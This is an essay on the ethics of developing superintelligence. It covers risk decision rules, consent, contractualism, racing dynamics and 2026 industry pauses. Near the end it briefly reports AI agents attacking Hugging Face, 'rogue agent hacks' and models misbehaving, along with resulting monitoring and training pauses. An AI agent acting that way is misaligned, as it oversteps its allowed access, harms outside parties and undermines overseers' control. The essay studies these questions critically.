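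On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says these documents should ideally become full safety cases, but admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

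Some of the proposed rules are quite strict. According to 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, must then review it, and any of them can stop the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a serious alarm in time. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence, and the company must publish what it learned after a serious incident.

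But the rules leave important gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only this stage of training, not a model's release or its use inside the company. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and Zvi would like the board and some of the technical staff to have one too. He also wants the company to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He thinks the proposal would be a great improvement but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

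*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so even with a perfect safety case, somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the same difficulty. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that could greatly increase the danger of such harm must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework defines the harm precisely but leaves "sufficiently" open, so it could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

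### Three rules for acting on uncertain odds

Suppose a company is ready to launch a powerful AI system. Half of the experts it trusts estimate a 1% chance that the system would kill everyone, and the other half estimate 10%. One more year of research would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever its size. A successful launch would prevent all of the 62 million deaths that now occur each year, and no rival is close to building anything similar.

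One rule is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. If the company trusts both groups equally, the risk is 5.5%, and a year's research would reduce it by 0.55 percentage points. On average, that would save 44 million of the eight billion people alive today, but 62 million people would die because of the delay, so the company should launch now. It should wait if it gives the pessimists more than three-quarters of the weight, but it may have no good way to decide how much weight they deserve.

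A precautionary rule avoids this problem by using the worst credible estimate. At a risk of 10%, a year's research saves 80 million lives on average, so the company should wait, and it should do the same in each of the next two years. After three years the risk has fallen to 7.3% and another year would save only 58 million lives, so the company should launch. This is probably less cautious than most people would expect from a precautionary rule. Hans Jonas's version is much stricter and would not let the company stake humanity's existence to gain a great benefit, whether the risk was 10% or 1%.

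The company may also be unsure about morality. Suppose it is 90% confident that only existing people matter and 10% confident that future people matter equally. It could weigh each moral theory by its probability, just as it weighed the experts. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future people, a year's research saves 55 trillion lives on average. A tenth of that is 5.5 trillion, far more than 62 million, so the company should wait. If humanity faced no other dangers, the company should keep waiting for more than a century.

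This way of weighing theories lets the one with the largest numbers win almost every time. In the example, even a one in a million chance that future people matter equally would make the company wait. In Bostrom's moral parliament, by contrast, delegates for the view that only existing people matter would have 90% of the votes and could insist on launching now. They might agree to a delay in return for something else, depending on the bargaining.

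Depending on which of the three rules it follows, the company should do anything from launching today to waiting longer than anyone now alive will live. The differences between the rules shrink as the risk rises. Once the company's own risk estimate is above about 8%, even the expected-value rule favors waiting for another year of research. Hubinger's estimate is above that level, and so was Amodei's in 2023. To defend launching such a system now, a developer with their estimates would have to show that another year of research would remove much less than a tenth of the risk, or that somebody else would launch first.

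## Whether those exposed to the risk must consent

A company that follows any of these rules makes the decision for everyone else. Häggström thinks Sam Altman acts worse than the taxi driver partly because the driver asks his passengers before he jumps the gap. Whether this difference matters depends on when people may put others at risk without asking them.

Philosophers have found it hard to say whether people must consent to the risks others impose on them. If everyone has a right not to be put at risk, nobody may drive, because even a careful driver might kill a pedestrian. But without such a right, you may play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, and you wrong him only if the gun goes off.

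In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates the victim's rights. As Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Nozick saw that a fixed limit, such as one in a million, doesn't fit the way people think about rights. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though the loss is trivial. People who accept no minimum size for a harm have no obvious reason to accept a minimum probability.

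McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* takes the common-sense view that only some risks require the consent of the person exposed. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* suggests that risk can be a matter of how normal a harm would be, as well as how probable. People look for a special explanation, such as a burst tyre, when a sober driver kills someone on a dry road, but not when a player dies at Russian roulette. By that test, building superintelligence today looks more like roulette than driving. Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so a loss of control would hardly need a special explanation.

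### Risks that people exchange

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. He thinks a greater total benefit isn't enough. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 deaths on average instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

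A rule that each risk must benefit the person who bears it would forbid driving, since a stranger's trip to the shops does nothing for you. You do benefit, though, from a practice that lets everyone drive, including you. The exchange of risks and benefits can also be less direct. You may breathe fumes from a factory whose goods you never buy, while someone in another town breathes fumes from the factory that makes your shoes.

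Hansson therefore proposes that people may be put at risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits each of them. "Equitable" matters because a system can benefit everyone and still be unfair. For example, a society might give one class all the dangerous jobs and almost none of the rewards, yet leave its members slightly better off than they would be living alone.

Frontier AI currently fits Hansson's rule badly. A farmer in Malawi can't impose a similar risk on OpenAI's staff in return, so any fairness would have to come from the benefits. If superintelligence cured his diseases as well as theirs, he might gain more than he risked. But nothing guarantees that he would get the treatments, and a general promise that humanity will benefit does not meet the rule, because a developer would have to justify exposing the farmer in particular.

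### Frick's vaccines

Contractualism, a theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires that an act be justifiable to each person. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle allowing it. People may object only on their own behalf, and different people's small objections don't add up to a large one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives an example in which we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann, no matter how many people would get headaches.

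Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what people suffer once the outcome is known. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a case about a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg in each child. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

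With the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 children will die. Death is much worse than a paralysed leg, so someone who judges ex post chooses the vaccine that paralyses. Frick chooses the riskier one. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child on average, compared with 8 for the other. Even if a child dies, Frick can say that he acted in that child's best interest. Scanlon originally judged risks ex post but later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

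Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it because of cases like this one. A villain has put 26 hostages in opaque glass boxes, one with thin glass and 25 with thick glass, and you don't know who is in which. If you let him shoot at the thin box, the person inside will die. If you don't, he will shoot at the other 25, and the hostages in them will survive but be disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of dying if he shoots at the thin box, an expected loss of 0.38, and a 25 in 26 chance of being disfigured if he shoots at the others, an expected loss of 0.48. If you judge ex ante, you should let one hostage die to spare the others disfigurement. But if the boxes were transparent and you could see Zeta behind the thin glass, you should save her. Rüger can't see why hiding who is in which box should change the answer.

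The ex post view has difficulties too. The 2012 paper *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they judge actual outcomes, they struggle to justify the risks of most public policies, since some people usually end up badly harmed. If they judge only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis.

### An old man and a child

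Imagine that a successful superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, while a failed one would kill everyone immediately. An old man has 5 years left without it, and a child has 70. If the risk of failure is *x*, the gamble raises the life expectancy of someone with *L* years left if

(1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) > *L*

which means that *x* must be below 20/(*L* + 20). The old man gains at any risk below 80%, but the child gains only below about 22%. This is a simple version of the calculation Bostrom used, applied to people of different ages instead of an average person. The table shows the average number of years that each would gain or lose.

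| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk at which the person gains | Change at a 10% risk | Change at a 30% risk | Change at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | +17.5 | +12.5 | +7.5 |
| 40 | 33% | +14 | +2 | −10 |
| 70 | 22% | +11 | −7 | −25 |

At a 10% risk, everyone in the table gains years of life on average, so if only length of life matters, nobody has an ex ante reason to object. At 30%, the child loses seven years on average. But a contractualist also has to consider objections to refusing the gamble, and refusing would deprive the old man of 12.5 years on average. His complaint is stronger than hers until the risk reaches about 35%. At 50%, she would lose 25 years and he would gain only 7.5, so she could reasonably reject the gamble.

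These results depend on treating all years as equally important. Someone who dies at ten has had far less life than someone who dies at 85, which is a reason to give the child's complaint more weight. The table also leaves out the option of launching after ten years of research, which the old man would probably not live to see. If that research would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, waiting would give the child an average of 16 more years than never launching, while launching now would give her two more.

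The assumption that everyone gains 20 years is also very generous. If the treatments never reach the farmer in Malawi, he gains nothing, and any risk above zero leaves him worse off. He could reject a gamble that rich people of every age would accept. A developer who wants to use the ex ante argument should therefore arrange, before launching, for people like him to get the benefits.

The gamble is harder to judge ex post. Frick's million children face separate risks, so some will almost certainly die, whereas everyone shares the risk from superintelligence, so at 10% there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Rüger's objection is also weaker here, because in an extinction everybody is behind the thin glass. If a contractualist gives full weight to any harm that might really occur, the child's possible loss of 70 years counts for more than the old man's loss of 20, and the gamble is wrong at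 almost any risk. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen looks for a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

Another proposal, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to treat a complaint as weaker only to the extent that harm is objectively unlikely, not because we are ignorant of the risk. Suppose a company's training method has an undiscovered flaw that is bound to make its system lethal. The company may sincerely estimate the risk at 10%, although the objective risk is close to 100%. On this view, the people exposed already have a very strong complaint, though the company can't know it. That seems a good reason to look for the flaw, but it doesn't much help the company decide when to stop looking.

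### A veto for eight billion people

Contractualists ask whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, and don't require anyone to have agreed to it. In Frick's vaccine example, someone has to decide for the children, but most people exposed to the risks of AI are adults who could consent or refuse for themselves.

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains the risks and the patient is free to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this gives a single non-expert a veto. Extending the idea to engineering projects creates a dilemma, which Häggström takes partly from Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). Either everyone affected has a veto and almost no large project can go ahead, or some people must bear the risk and can't opt out, which Hansson thinks it is wrong to call informed consent. He concludes that informed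 consent doesn't work for people who are dealt with as a group.

Giving each person a veto would stop superintelligence, because even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. Most people would think such a veto too strict, though someone who thinks nobody may gamble with another person's life could accept the result.

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers the same problem for deliberate changes to the climate, such as reflecting sunlight back into space. He distinguishes explicit consent from implied consent, which people show by what they do, and hypothetical consent, which they would give if asked in suitable conditions. He warns against naively insisting on explicit consent, because that presupposes a disputed political ideal. Implied consent won't help AI companies much, however, because someone who uses ChatGPT to write a letter hasn't agreed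 to let OpenAI build superintelligence, and billions of people have never used ChatGPT.

Consent could also come from communities, which is a middle way between asking each person and asking nobody. The Oxford Principles, the best-known ethical standards for geoengineering, call for the prior informed consent of all affected communities, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice*. A community could decide by vote, so no individual would have a veto.

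Häggström agrees that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit, but he still thinks AI companies need democratic consent from the whole population. Even if nobody died, he argues, their success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he says neither condition is met. In *Full speed ahead!*, he goes further and asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

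A majority can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes, who would also die if the gamble failed. But people who lose a fair vote have had a say, unlike people who were given no vote. Henning argues in *Numbers without aggregation* that people have a claim to a say in a decision about whom to rescue because of what they stand to lose. The same reasoning applies to a decision about whom to endanger. Democracies already vote on matters of life and death, such as whether to go to war, and people who voted against a war can still accept that their government had the right to decide.

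### The charge of tyranny

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks AI companies have already shown contempt for democracy. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres accuses them of "a form of tyranny" for building, without the public's permission, what they believe will be the most powerful technology ever. Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new product might explode and kill everyone in North America. Torres thinks the authorities would rush to arrest the company's head, and that a sane society would treat the heads of AI companies similarly, given their own estimates of the danger.

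Altman once seemed to share part of this concern. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he were an outsider, he would wonder why OpenAI's founders got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never did this, and his question still needs an answer. Its board now consists of Altman and seven others, most of them current or former executives. Torres concludes that Altman was lying, though Altman may simply have abandoned the plan.

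Torres makes a related complaint about Amodei, who wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI and believes that well-built AI could revive democracy. Torres argues that if Amodei values democracy so highly, he should let people decide now whether anyone builds superintelligence. Torres also believes that Altman and Amodei want to upload their minds to computers and colonise the universe. The objection about consent doesn't depend on these motives, because a developer who only wanted to cure cancer would still be endangering people without asking them.

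"Tyranny" is too strong a word while elected governments could still stop the companies, for example if Congress banned superintelligence, because a tyrant rules people who can't remove him. The word would be more accurate if a company built a system that no government could control, since people would then have lost their last chance to refuse.

### What polls can show

Torres thinks the public would probably vote to end AI development, and cites polls. In a 2026 Pew Research Center study, half of American adults said that "the increased use of AI in daily life" made them feel more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. A survey by Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, found that 53% of employees in the United States had a negative view of AI and 43% a positive one, down from 81% in 2019. Torres doesn't say how many people took part in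 either survey, or exactly what Glassdoor asked.

Neither result measures what Americans think about superintelligence. Someone can worry about deepfakes and still want AI to cure cancer, and people who enjoy using a chatbot may want a ban on anything much smarter. Being concerned about AI in daily life also doesn't imply wanting to shut down the companies.

*Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports an older survey in which 912 college graduates put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%, close to the 3% that AI experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Graduates aren't typical of the public, and opinions may have changed since then. The survey also measured what people expected to happen rather than what they were willing to accept.

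Even a perfect poll about superintelligence would not be consent, because people who answer a poll only give an opinion, often without hearing the risks explained. Consenting knowingly means giving someone else permission to do something, and that permission can usually be withdrawn. A surgeon would still have to ask the patient for permission even if 90% of the public approved of heart surgery, and a thousand people chosen at random for a poll can't give permission for everyone else.

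A favourable poll wouldn't entitle a company to build superintelligence. Unfavourable polls aren't a formal refusal, but they do make it harder for a company to assume that people would agree if asked.

### Three replies

Developers can point out that nobody voted for the steam engine or the internet. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have stopped the technological progress that made the world rich. But voters could have banned cars after seeing the harm they did, and by choosing not to, they gave a kind of late consent. Late consent may be enough for an ordinary chatbot, but if an AI caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to give it.

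A more promising reply is that elected governments know about the work and allow it. Häggström would answer that voters have never had an election about AI risk. That standard is demanding, since hardly any law gets its own election, and voters usually choose representatives to decide such things. If Congress debated superintelligence and openly permitted companies to build it, they would have real democratic authority, at least from Americans. But so far they have relied mostly on the absence of a law against it, which may only mean that legislators are slow or divided. A company that has lobbied to keep the law weak has even less right to treat that absence as the public's choice.

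One reply is that people would consent if they understood the benefits. Some probably would, because in the example everyone gains at a 10% risk. But doctors rely on what a patient would have wanted only when they can't ask her, for instance because she is unconscious. A company can ask the public, so if it guessed at people's wishes instead, it would be open to the charge of paternalism that Häggström made against Bostrom's kind of reasoning.

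It is also hard to know what well-informed people would choose. Hansson notes that philosophers have never agreed on how people would decide about risks under ideal conditions. John Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society should make the worst outcome as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should choose the highest average welfare. Someone who applied Harsanyi's rule to the table could accept a 10% risk of dying for another 20 years of life, but someone who applied Rawls's rule would refuse because the worst outcome is immediate death.

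Refusing the risk doesn't show a lack of understanding, either. Hansson argues that for people who can't check the experts' work, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. He imagines carefully checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked whether to pull the trigger, he could reasonably say no.

### Children, future people and other countries

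More than two billion of the people exposed to the risk are children, who can't vote or give informed consent. Parents can consent to a dangerous operation that a sick child needs, but not to one that endangers a healthy child to treat her grandfather. Building superintelligence could similarly endanger children to benefit older people. At a 30% risk, people with 40 years left or fewer would live longer on average, while children would lose years. Adults who voted only in their own interest might therefore accept a risk that was bad for their children. Many parents would probably vote differently because they care more about their children than about two extra years for themselves, but the children would still depend on their goodwill.

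Future people can't consent, and it isn't clear that this gives us a reason for restraint. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that the debate about whether future generations would consent to heritable genetic changes is so confused that informed consent provides no reason to restrict them. His point is plausible for extinction, since nothing can be imposed on people who never exist. Anyone who thinks their absence would be a terrible loss needs the impersonal view to explain why. But if AI instead caused a permanent loss of human control, later generations would live with the result of a risk they had no chance to object to. They would have a complaint, even if they owed their existence to the same events.

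Most living adults have no say either. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave out 24 of every 25 people at risk. Someone in Kenya can't vote for Congress or influence the Chinese government, but would die in the same catastrophe. No institution could hold the worldwide vote that Häggström wants. Governments could agree on a treaty instead, but some of them don't represent their own people. If only the United States and China negotiated the treaty, most of humanity would have no say in it.

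The need for consent can also count against a ban. The old man with five years left hasn't agreed to wait, and a law against superintelligence might deprive him of his only chance of a longer life. However, a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to leave someone alone, and the old man has no right to a treatment that endangers everybody else. But a government that enforces a ban restricts people's freedom, so it needs democratic authority too.

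Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and can be overridden, because the climate crisis is worsening and the response has been slow. An AI company could claim a similar emergency if a reckless rival were about to build superintelligence. But AI companies create this emergency themselves by racing one another, whereas the planet would keep warming even if everyone abandoned geoengineering. A company that helped to start the race has a weaker claim to act without consent than one that joined only to make it safer.

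## Whether it matters that others would build anyway

A company that goes ahead without consent because a reckless rival is close behind is relying on a prediction about the rival. People usually argue, "If we stop, someone worse will build it." This could mean that stopping would change nothing, that it would make things worse, or that a developer isn't responsible for a catastrophe that was going to happen anyway. Each claim needs different support, and the first two contradict each other.

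### If stopping changed nothing

Closing Anthropic would save nobody if its engineers, chips and customers all moved to its rivals and the next dangerous model still appeared on the same day with the same safeguards. This is an extreme case of replaceability, the claim that an act makes little difference because someone else would do the same.

But if others would build the same AI anyway, Anthropic can't take credit for its benefits either. If a rival would have found the same cancer drug on the same day, Anthropic's work cures nobody who would otherwise have stayed sick. Its profits would then be the main benefit left to weigh against its part in a dangerous enterprise.

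In practice, the leading developers are not that replaceable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively, and Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls a six-week delay "very substantial". If six weeks matter that much to the race, Anthropic's departure would matter a great deal. Amodei also can't argue that Anthropic is replaceable, because he believes it makes the whole industry safer.

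A single engineer is easier to replace, and resigning may delay the next model by only an hour or so. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), explained why an effect that small can still matter. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases the current to every victim by an amount too small to feel, but together they leave all the victims in agony. Parfit thought every torturer acted wrongly. Similarly, a thousand engineers who each bring a dangerous model forward by one hour together bring it forward by six weeks.

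### George and the weapons laboratory

The claim that stopping makes things worse is more serious. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the post will go to a man who has no such scruples and will push the research faster.

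A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this answer overlooked that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He also thought it unreasonable to ask a man to abandon the commitments his life is built on whenever somebody else's plans make that useful.

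One person's integrity may seem to matter little when eight billion lives are at risk, and Williams did not think it always came first. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, but their captain offers to free 19 if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. But Jim can see the captives and has heard the offer, while an AI developer has only its own estimate that fewer people will die if it builds.

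George's case also supports AI companies less than it seems to. He would do good by working slowly in the laboratory, but a frontier company that worked slowly would soon lose its place to the rivals it was worried about. Because it has to work about as fast as they do, its position is closer to that of a George who must match the zealot's output to keep his job and hopes to make the weapons safer to store.

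A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic with rough numbers. The commenter supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only a 60% chance if anyone else does, and concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet.

This makes building look a little too good, because Anthropic might stay in the race and lose. If it has a 30% chance of getting there first, staying in raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to only 66%, before subtracting any harm from faster competition. Its rivals might also respond if it stopped. Suppose there is a probability *r* that they would slow down too, and that AI would then have a 90% chance of going well. Stopping is better if

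90*r* + 60(1 − *r*) > 66

which is true when *r* is above 20%. So even if every rival is more dangerous than Anthropic, stopping could be the better bet if there were a one in four chance that they would follow.

### Harms that people do together

Suppose two gunmen, acting separately, shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If this excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, even though together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act by itself makes nobody worse off.

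He also suggested that the group that does the harm is the smallest group of people who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. Suppose any one of five companies could build a lethal system this year, and all five are trying. Preventing the catastrophe would require all five to stop, so the group includes all five but not someone who only studies their models from outside.

The American philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases accountability on shared intentions instead. Thousands of airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and hardly any of them made much difference to the result. Kutz thinks each was accountable because he intentionally took part in what they did together. This fits the employees of one company quite well, since they all work on the same models. It fits rival companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI badly, because they are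 trying to beat each other and have no joint plan, so Parfit's gunmen are the better comparison for them.

"It would have happened anyway" is therefore a poor excuse on its own. A getaway driver is still to blame even if the gang had another driver ready. But unlike Parfit's gunmen, a careful developer may be trying to protect the potential victims. If its work lowers everyone's chance of dying, it has a good defence, though only because stopping would make things worse.

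The excuse also depends on a forecast. A developer that mistakenly expects others to build may cause a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened.

### When danger changes the game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as a classic prisoner's dilemma, as Häggström did. Whether that description fits depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

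Suppose you are one of two developers, and let *p* be the chance that building causes a catastrophe, which is worth zero to both of you. The invented payoffs below show what you would get in each case.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain** | 10 | 4(1 − *p*) |
| **You build** | 14(1 − *p*) | 8(1 − *p*) |

At a 10% risk, you get 12.6 by building alone and 10 if you both hold back. If your rival builds, you get 7.2 by building too and 3.6 by holding back. Building is therefore better for you whatever your rival does, and the same reasoning applies to your rival. In this prisoner's dilemma, you both build and get 7.2 each, though you would each get 10 if you both held back.

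If your rival stops, you do better by stopping too when *p* is above about 29%, because 14(1 − *p*) is then less than 10. But if your rival builds, you still do better by building, because 8(1 − *p*) is always more than 4(1 − *p*). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two developers will both stop if they trust each other to, but otherwise both will build, even though each would prefer that neither did.

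How much trust you need depends on the danger. If you think your rival will restrain with probability *q*, you do better on average by restraining when

*q* > 0.4(1 − *p*)/*p*

| Chance of catastrophe | Building alone | Both building | Restraining alone | How sure you must be that your rival will restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | No certainty is enough |
| 30% | 9.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 93% |
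| 40% | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 60% |
| 60% | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 27% |

People who disagree about *p* therefore also disagree about what developers owe one another. If *p* is 10%, a promise to stop won't hold without a penalty, because both sides would gain by breaking it. A developer who wants the better outcome then has to support rules that somebody will enforce. If *p* is 40%, neither side would want to break the promise if it expected the other to keep it, so a developer's main duty is to be open enough for its rival to trust it.

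The example also gives a way to test whether a developer is sincere when it says it builds because others would anyway. A developer who thinks the risk is 10% would build even if every rival stopped, so that isn't its real reason. Only a developer who puts the risk above the 29% threshold can honestly give it. Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25% is below the threshold, but the threshold depends on the payoffs assumed in the example, so his estimate doesn't show what he would do if rivals stopped.

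The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If you put it at 40% and your rival puts it at 10%, your rival will build whatever you do, and you will probably build too because you know that. You would both have stopped if your rival had agreed with your estimate and trusted you. Anyone who finds good evidence of danger therefore has a strong reason to publish it, and hiding it from a rival is a serious wrong.

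These payoffs describe what the developers want, which can differ from what they are morally permitted to do. The payoff of 14 for building alone could include market share and military power, which are worth nothing to a farmer in Malawi who shares the risk. The example also assumes that the risk is the same regardless of who builds or how many do.

### A race with corners to cut

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first powerful AI in which the risk depends on the developers' choices. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfectly safe). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's level of care is *s*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *s*.

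A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, so it has no reason to cut corners. At *e* = 1, it thinks losing is as bad as extinction.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3, with *e* = 1. If the leader chose a level of care above 0.3, the other team could win by taking fewer precautions, and would choose to. So the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be perfectly safe and still win.

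The table shows the average chance of catastrophe in the model when each team responds to the others as well as it can. Each team's capability can be anywhere between 0 and 2, and *e* is again 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's advantage over the next team is likely to be smaller, so the leader can't take as many precautions without being overtaken. But if there is little enmity between the teams, an extra team can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions and still win.

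Knowledge is dangerous because it can give teams a reason to cut corners. Two teams that know nothing about their positions have little reason to do so, since any given shortcut will probably not decide the race. Once they discover that they are almost level, they know that a small shortcut could decide it. Less enmity between teams also lowers the risk substantially. If each of five teams that know nothing about their positions valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the risk would fall from 60% to 20%.

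In the model, rivals who can see how close they are take more risks. This counts against OpenAI's decision, reported by NDTV Profit, to keep publishing its perplexity scores despite their commercial sensitivity. OpenAI wants the scores to support a shared limit, and they could help to enforce one if every company had to obey it, but the model has no such agreements. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that more care always means less speed, which exaggerates the danger if customers prefer safer products.

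### One optimist is enough

Companies could also build something dangerous without racing at all. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe how in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five groups could each carry out a project that is in fact too dangerous. They all want to do the right thing, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the project safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

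1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Each group is right nine times in ten, but the most optimistic one decides the outcome for everyone. If the groups voted and went ahead only if a majority agreed, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 0.9%.

"Someone will build it" could therefore be true even if every developer were honest and careful. But that someone may be the developer who has misjudged the risk, so a company that uses the argument should ask whether it has made that mistake. Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and five groups independently judge it, each with a 90% chance of being right in either case. If one group thinks it is safe and the other four disagree, the chance that it is safe is about 1 in 730. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think the lone group should usually defer to the others, even if it can't find a flaw in its own reasoning.

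These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI companies use similar tests, so they may all make the same mistake. The chance that somebody goes ahead would then be closer to 10%, but a vote would offer much less protection.

A company also can't assume that its rivals are building AI because they judge it safe. Pachocki and Amodei have both said that the field is moving too fast, yet they are building partly because others are. Five companies building AI may therefore not reflect five independent judgements that it is safe.

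### Restraint in 2026 and who matched it

Companies held back several times in 2026, which gives some evidence about whether rivals follow. The early evidence was discouraging. In February, Anthropic rewrote its promise to delay models that might cause a catastrophe. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, an unsigned article that relies on Axios, the company would now hold such a model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

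Anthropic promises to use up a lead but not to fall behind. This is reasonable if you accept that falling behind would make everyone less safe. But Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, and two nearly level companies could both conclude that they had no significant lead and go ahead. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this exception could apply much of the time.

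The company held back Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. Axios reports that on 4 June the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide.

The summer's pauses followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed the work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power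 as the work it monitored.

Anthropic at first said that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Perhaps it didn't count a partial pause as slowing down. Its own models had also misbehaved, in two incidents that it disclosed in late July. Since both companies were dealing with their own failures, the two pauses are weak evidence that either company was copying the other.

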